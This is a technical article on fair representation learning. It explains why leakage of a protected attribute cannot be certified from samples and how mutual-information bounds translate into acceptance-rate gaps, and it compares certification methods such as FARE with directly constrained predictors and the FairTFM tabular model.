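Both kinds of probe fall to chance on the last-word vector, but it revealed little to begin with. With 2,500 test records, each score has a margin of about 1.6 points, so the improvement for the neural network is within the noise. The difference between the two kinds of vector is much clearer, because probes can still predict race well above chance from the average over all words, taken from the same model and prompts. When Liu and colleagues trained the adversary on that vector instead, the lowest score was still 30.8%.

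The neural network's score on the treated vector also did not stay at chance. It rose from 20.6% at step 1,200 to 22.8% at step 2,000 of the same training run. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing a saved version of the model by testing the exact vector that the hospital will store. Even with this check, the generated summaries reveal some group information. A separate classifier identified race from them 29.9% of the time, about the same as from summaries written by clinicians.

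### Why an estimate of mutual information cannot certify low leakage

It may seem simpler to skip the probes and estimate I(Z;S) from a sample. Most estimators for high-dimensional data are themselves trained networks that give a lower bound, so they can miss a leak just as a probe can. Contrastive estimates also have the logarithmic ceiling mentioned earlier. For another estimator, known as NWJ, Xu and colleagues prove that the variance with N samples is at least

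(e^I − 1)/N

when its network is optimal, where I is the true mutual information in nats. For a yes-or-no attribute, I is at most 0.69 nats and neither limit is a serious obstacle. They do matter for a designer who computes leakage as I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S), because both terms can be large. If I(Z;X) is 20 nats, the NWJ estimate from 10,000 samples has a standard deviation of at least 220 nats.

Counting does not work when Z is a list of exact numbers, because every person in the sample has a different Z. Each value then appears to determine the group, so the estimated leakage is always the full H(S). Dividing Z into coarse cells avoids this, but it can also merge values that distinguish one group from another.

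A better estimator cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose Z has 100 independent components, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their signs divide the possible values of Z into 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) cells. In a "coin-flip" population, a separate coin flip, unrelated to Z, decides each person's group, so leakage is zero. In a "code-book" population, one coin flip per cell, made in advance, decides the group of everyone in that cell, so Z determines the group and leakage is one bit.

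In a sample of a million people, the chance that any two share a cell is less than 10⁻¹⁸. If no two people share a cell, the groups in the code-book sample are also independent coin flips, so the two samples can't be told apart. A method that gives a correct upper limit 95% of the time for every population must report a limit of at least one bit for nearly all code-book samples. It must therefore report at least one bit for nearly all coin-flip samples too, even though nothing leaks there, which makes its limit useless.

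An attacker who has only labelled examples cannot exploit the code-book population either, but someone who has the code book can read every person's group. Testing can therefore give reasonable evidence about recipients who must learn from data, but not about those who know how the encoder stores group information.

A sample of a high-dimensional representation Z is not enough to support a guarantee about all recipients. One option is to assume, as Akbari and colleagues do, that any dependence between Z and the protected attribute S is smooth. They assume this because sharply peaked functions can make Z and S appear dependent in any finite sample, even when they are independent. Another option is to add noise of known size, as local differential privacy does, which limits leakage without having to estimate it.

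The designer can also restrict Z to a small number of values and count how often each occurs in each group. If Z and S are independent, the estimated leakage from N people is too high by about

(K − 1)(G − 1)/(2N) nats

on average, where K is the number of values and G the number of groups. With 16 values, two groups and 10,000 people, that is less than 0.001 nats. With 1,000 values it is 0.05 nats, which is already too much to confirm a leakage limit of 0.01.

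## What low leakage guarantees for decisions

Suppose a data holder has shown, by counting values or adding noise, that Z leaks at most 0.01 nats about the group S. A regulator will want to know how unequal a bank's decisions Ŷ can be if they are based on Z. By the data-processing inequality, I(Ŷ;S) is also at most 0.01 nats. But *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* points out that this inequality alone implies nothing about the difference between the groups' acceptance rates.

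### From nats to percentage points

By Pinsker's inequality, two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities a and m of "yes" satisfy D(a ‖ m) ≥ 2(a − m)², with D measured in nats.

Let group A make up a share p of the population, let a and b be the acceptance rates in groups A and B, and let Δ be the gap |a − b|. The overall acceptance rate is m = pa + (1 − p)b, which differs from a by (1 − p)Δ and from b by pΔ. The information that the decision carries about the group is the average relative entropy between each group's decisions and everyone's:

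I(Ŷ;S) = p D(a ‖ m) + (1 − p) D(b ‖ m)
≥ 2p(1 − p)²Δ² + 2(1 − p)p²Δ²
= 2p(1 − p)Δ².

Since I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S), every classifier that uses Z alone satisfies

Δ ≤ √( I(Z;S) / (2p(1 − p)) ).

The table gives this limit in percentage points.

| Leakage (nats) | Equal groups | Smaller group is 10% | Smaller group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.1 | 23.6 | 71.1 |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

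Because the bound grows with the square root of the leakage, cutting the guaranteed gap to a tenth requires cutting the leakage to a hundredth. A hostile user could produce gaps close to these limits. With groups of equal size, the weak random label from the earlier privacy example comes within rounding error of the bound. A leakage limit that looks strict can still permit severe discrimination against a small minority. When the smaller group is 1% of the population, a rule that accepts 82% of the majority and 18% of the minority leaks only 0.0096 nats about group membership.

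With more than two groups, the same argument applies to any pair with shares pᵢ and pⱼ, and gives

Δ ≤ √( I(Z;S)(pᵢ + pⱼ) / (2pᵢpⱼ) ).

With nine equal groups, 0.01 nats allows up to 30 points between two of them.

*Controllable Guarantees* proves a bound of the same kind, in which the leakage must be at least a strictly increasing, convex function of the gap, such as 2p(1 − p)Δ². Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, found a mutual-information bound too conservative for practical use. To guarantee a gap of at most 15 points, that bound required a leakage of at most 0.0025, although 0.035 was enough in practice. For groups of equal size, Pinsker's inequality requires at most 0.011 nats. A leakage of 0.035 doesn't guarantee the 15-point limit in general, because some encoders that leak 0.035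 nats allow a gap of 26 points.

Some rules use the ratio of acceptance rates instead of the difference. Luo and colleagues mention the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, a test of whether one group's hiring rate is at least four fifths of another's. If an employer hires 3% of one group and 1% of an equally large one, the gap is only two percentage points, and the decisions carry 0.0027 nats of information about group membership. But the ratio is one third, far below 80%. When few applicants succeed, a small gap therefore does little to show that the ratio is acceptable.

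### What parity leaves out

Even zero leakage guarantees only that acceptance rates match across groups. Suppose a lender receives 100 applicants from each group, and Z is a yes-or-no mark that half of each group has. If the lender accepts everyone with the mark, it accepts 50 applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 20 |
| Have the mark and would repay | 50 | 20 |
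| Have the mark and would not repay | 0 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate among those who would repay | 83% | 100% |
| Acceptance rate among those who would not | 0% | 38% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 70% |

The mark contains no information about the group, but the decisions violate equalized odds and are less accurate for group B. The 30 people in group B who receive loans they can't repay may be worse off than if the lender had refused them. Monnier and colleagues express equal accuracy as zero mutual information between S and whether the decision was correct. In this example, the mutual information is 0.047 bits.

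A designer who needs equalized odds can apply Pinsker's inequality separately to people with the same outcome y:

Δ_y ≤ √( I(Z;S|Y=y) / (2p_y(1 − p_y)) ),

where p_y is group A's share of the people with that outcome. For students who would finish the college course, the pairing encoder leaks 0.0058 bits, or 0.0040 nats, and group A makes up 60% of them. The bound is 9.2 points, and the actual gap between 67% and 75% is 8.3. The designer has to know Y to compute this limit, so it can't cover tasks that nobody has chosen yet.

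Low leakage also doesn't guarantee that similar people will be treated similarly, the standard that Dwork and colleagues proposed. An encoder that gives everyone a random label leaks nothing, but a bank that lends according to the label treats identical applicants differently. Useful encoders can have the same problem. In Rassouli and Gündüz's four-value example, the best independent encoder gives 94% of people with the first value of X one output and the other 6% a different one.

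Groups can become more equal without anyone benefiting. Jones and Glocker cite evidence of "levelling down", in which a method narrows the difference between groups by making results worse for the group that was doing better. Reporting each group's acceptance and error rates alongside the gap would reveal levelling down.

### When the recipient knows something else

The bound covers decisions based on Z alone. If the bank also holds its own data W about each applicant, the relevant quantity is

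I(Z,W;S) = I(W;S) + I(Z;S|W).

A limit on I(Z;S) restricts neither term on the right-hand side. Z and W can each be independent of the group and still identify it when combined, as with the college's pairing and crossing encoders.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that two sets of features can each allow no unfairness, even when a malicious user makes the decisions, but allow the maximum possible unfairness when combined. They also prove that adding a feature never reduces the worst unfairness a malicious user can cause, since the user can always ignore it. For a user who only wants accuracy, adding the same feature can make decisions more or less fair, depending on which other features are available.

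A data holder who knows what W contains can limit I(Z;S|W) instead. A credit bureau, though, rarely knows everything its clients have on file, and a client can buy more data later. The bureau could forbid clients to combine Z with other records, but the guarantee would then depend on clients obeying the contract as well as on the encoder.

### When the population changes

Lechner and colleagues' main criticism is of representations meant to be fair for every later task. They prove that for any fixed yes-or-no decision rule that doesn't treat everyone alike, some population makes the rule almost completely unfair by the standard of parity. To prove this, they only have to choose who applies. If the rule accepts someone in one group and rejects someone in the other, then in a population made up of such people, the two groups' acceptance rates differ by 100 percentage points.

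In the college example, the pairing encoder labels type 1 "high" and type 4 "low". If only those two types apply, a college that admits everyone marked "high" accepts all of group A and none of group B. If group A's applicants are instead 60% type 1 and 40% type 2, while group B's are 40% type 3 and 60% type 4, the groups' admission rates still differ by 20 points. Leakage rises from zero to 0.029 bits, even though the encoder has not changed.

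Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, whereas the data used to design the representation had 10,000 and 20,000. This example is misleading because group sizes alone don't affect parity. A rule that accepts 30% of each group still does so when more people from one group apply. The gap in acceptance rates changes only if the mix of applicants within a group changes.

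If the mix of people within each group changes so that no event's probability moves by more than η, each acceptance rate moves by at most η, and the gap between them grows by at most 2η. In the example with 60% and 40%, η is 0.1 and the gap grows by 20 points, the most this bound allows. A data holder can't guarantee parity for every possible population, but can plan for a moderate change and check new applicants for a larger one. A change in how X relates to Y doesn't affect the parity guarantee, because parity doesn't involve Y.

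The impossibility result also treats the representation as a fixed function of X. An encoder with local differential privacy adds enough noise to limit the gap in every population to

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

which is 5 points at ε = 0.1 and 46 points at ε = 1. This is the only guarantee here that survives an arbitrary change of population. As the earlier college calculation showed, though, the noise also removes much of the information about the outcome.

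Lechner and colleagues prove a limit on equalized odds that applies even if the population stays the same. Suppose a credit bureau wants to use one representation, Z, to predict both who will repay a credit card and who will repay a mortgage. It wants Z to allow perfect predictions on both tasks and every classifier built on Z to satisfy equalized odds for both. This is impossible if the groups' repayment rates differ on either task.

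The proof uses each outcome as a prediction of the other. If Z allows perfect predictions, the card outcome is itself a classifier built on Z, so it must satisfy equalized odds for the mortgage task, and vice versa. Among people with the same mortgage outcome, the card repayment rate must therefore match across groups, and among people with the same card outcome, the mortgage repayment rate must match too. When all four combinations of outcomes occur in each group, these conditional rates determine the proportion of each combination, so the groups must have the same repayment rates. The theorem needs an exception for tasks that are exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and default on the same loan, because a representation that contains only the true outcome then satisfies every condition even if repayment rates differ between groups.

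Perfect prediction is a demanding requirement, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful compromises. Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2019) reach a more positive conclusion for parity in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*. They learn one representation shared across several related tasks and derive bounds on how well its accuracy and parity carry over to new tasks. Given Lechner and colleagues' counterexamples, any such bound must assume that the new tasks have similar applicants to the old ones.

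### Certificates from a finite sample

The calculations so far assume that the leakage or the gap is known. A data holder has only a sample, and needs a limit that holds with high confidence for the population the sample came from. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) obtains one by restricting the encoder to a small number of possible outputs, or cells.

The encoder is a decision tree that sends everyone in a leaf to the same value of Z. Its splits are chosen to separate people by outcome while keeping the groups evenly mixed in each leaf. In a six-leaf example, one leaf holds everyone over 24 who has a bachelor's degree or higher and works in science, business or management. Simple rules like these make the representation much easier to explain than a neural network's.

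The certificate relies on the fact that the largest parity gap any classifier can produce from Z is 2B − 1, where B is the balanced accuracy of the best possible attempt to guess the group. With k cells, the best guess in each cell is whichever group is more likely to land there, so

B = Σᵢ P(zᵢ) · max{ P(A|zᵢ)/(2P(A)), P(B|zᵢ)/(2P(B)) }.

Jovanović and colleagues compute an upper limit on this sum in three steps:

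1. Use the training data to put confidence limits on the overall group shares P(A) and P(B).
2. Use separate validation data to put confidence limits on the group shares within every cell.
3. Use a third sample to limit the error in averaging over the cells.

The chances of error in the three steps add up to at most 5%. The method assumes that the samples are independent draws from the population where the recipient will use Z, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the data or the classifier the recipient will train.

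The certificate depends heavily on the number of cells. Suppose each sample contains 10,000 people, the groups are equally large, and every cell in the sample is perfectly balanced. Splitting the 5% allowance into 2% for each of the first two steps and 1% for the third gives a certificate of about 6 points with two cells and 40 points with 100 cells. The sample contains no sign of a leak in either case, and the larger figure comes from the uncertainty about cells that contain only 100 people each.

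The same difficulty appears in real data. Jovanović and colleagues trained a classifier on one of their representations of the Heritage Health records, with age as the protected attribute. It had 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points, while the certified limit was 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit.

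The certificates were often much weaker when representations of the Health data were used for five new tasks. Classifiers with measured gaps of at most 20 points had certified limits between 48 and 73 points. Part of the difference is unavoidable because a certificate has to cover the most discriminatory classifier possible, not only the ones that someone trained, but a limit of 73 points would still not reassure many regulators.

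Luo and colleagues let the user choose the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. Their method trains an encoder and an adversary on one part of the data, then tests the encoder on people who were not in the training data. For the test, it pairs people from the two groups, compares the adversary's predictions for them, and computes a confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within ε of zero, the method releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't try another encoder on the same test data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck. Computing 20 certificates at 95% confidence and publishing only the best one creates the same problem.

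In tests on Adult, Heritage Health and Californian income records, with δ = 0.1 and 20 different training samples, the method stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs and almost always found a solution. Most of the six competing methods violated the limit more often, especially when the classifier was trained to predict the protected attribute. *FARE* also met the limits reliably, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted.

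Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% failure rate, since a method that never failed in 20 runs could still have a failure rate of almost 14%. A more serious weakness is the assumption that the adversary is the best possible one. The confidence interval accounts for the limited number of people tested, but not for leaks the adversary missed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their trained network only approximates the best adversary. For an encoder with unrestricted numerical outputs, a failed probe cannot certify low leakage for the same reason.

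*FARE*'s guarantee is stronger, although its numbers look worse. Luo and colleagues' test is better suited to a data holder who is mainly worried about ordinary classifiers and wants a more flexible representation. Both certificates apply only to the population they were computed for, so they have to be recomputed when the applicants change.

### Constraining one predictor instead

An organisation making a single decision can avoid most of these difficulties by controlling that decision directly. It can train a predictor with a fairness penalty, as Monnier and colleagues do, or adjust the cut-offs afterwards, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. It can choose equalized odds or equal accuracy instead of parity, and measure the result on new people. With 5,000 people from each group, the 95% margin of error for a single finished predictor's gap between groups is at most about two percentage points.

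In principle, requiring exact parity reduces accuracy no more with a representation than with a single predictor, if both see only X, because a predictor Ŷ that satisfies parity is itself a zero-leakage representation with two values. In practice, a directly constrained predictor is easier to train and test, and if the law allows it to use S, it can do things that no encoder of X can. For fair allocation, Cerrato and colleagues also prefer, for now, the better-understood methods that constrain a predictor.

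The comparison is less one-sided when there are many tasks. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes FairTFM, a network pretrained on 300,000 synthetic tables. During pretraining, the network learns to hide whichever attribute is marked as protected. A user then supplies a table of labelled examples and names the protected attribute, and the network makes predictions for new people without further training. The paper tests it on 120 tasks from US census surveys, covering five outcomes, three protected attributes and eight states.

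| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a pretrained model without fairness training | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| FairTFM, low fairness weight | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, high fairness weight | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Results for individual tasks can differ greatly from these averages. For the high weight, the paper reports an average parity gap of 5.9 points with a standard deviation of 14. Gaps can't be negative, so with this spread at least one must have been above 35 points. A bank with a single task should therefore measure its own gap instead of relying on the average.

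The paper also compares FairTFM with Exponentiated Gradient, a method that trains an ordinary classifier under an explicit fairness constraint. On income records from Alabama, FairTFM matched or beat the constrained classifiers on equalized odds when the protected attribute was gender, but did worse when it was age. FairTFM's main advantage is that one pretrained model handled every task, while the constrained classifiers had to be retrained for each.

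In a further experiment, the researchers trained logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on FairTFM's internal vectors, on the raw data, and on the outputs of two older methods. FairTFM's vectors gave competitive trade-offs between accuracy and fairness with all three classifiers. Correlation Remover, an older method that removes only linear dependence on the protected attribute, worked best with logistic regression but made XGBoost's decisions much less fair when the protected attribute was gender. A data holder who had tested only logistic regression could have released data that made a client's decisions less fair.

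Testing three classifiers is better than testing one, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for every classifier. The paper defines a fair representation as one with I(Z;S|Y) = 0, the condition for equalized odds. But its adversary isn't given Y when predicting S, so training pushes towards I(Z;S) = 0, the condition for parity. As shown earlier, a useful representation can't satisfy both conditions when the groups have different rates of a yes-or-no outcome.

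A representation is still worth learning when its recipients will make decisions that the holder can't supervise. Constraining each predictor separately isn't enough, because if the holder releases one score per task, the scores can together reveal the group even when each satisfies parity. *FairNVT* points out that a fair classifier's internal vectors can also reveal the group to anyone who reuses them.

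The case for low-leakage representations is strongest for an organization like a credit bureau that serves many lenders, provided that parity is the right standard and the lenders know little else about the applicants. Such a bureau would do well to start with a small number of cells and a *FARE* certificate, accepting some loss of accuracy in return for a limit it can defend. If the lenders already hold detailed files on the same people, the bureau can't offer much assurance by changing its own data, and a regulator would learn more by auditing the lenders' decisions.
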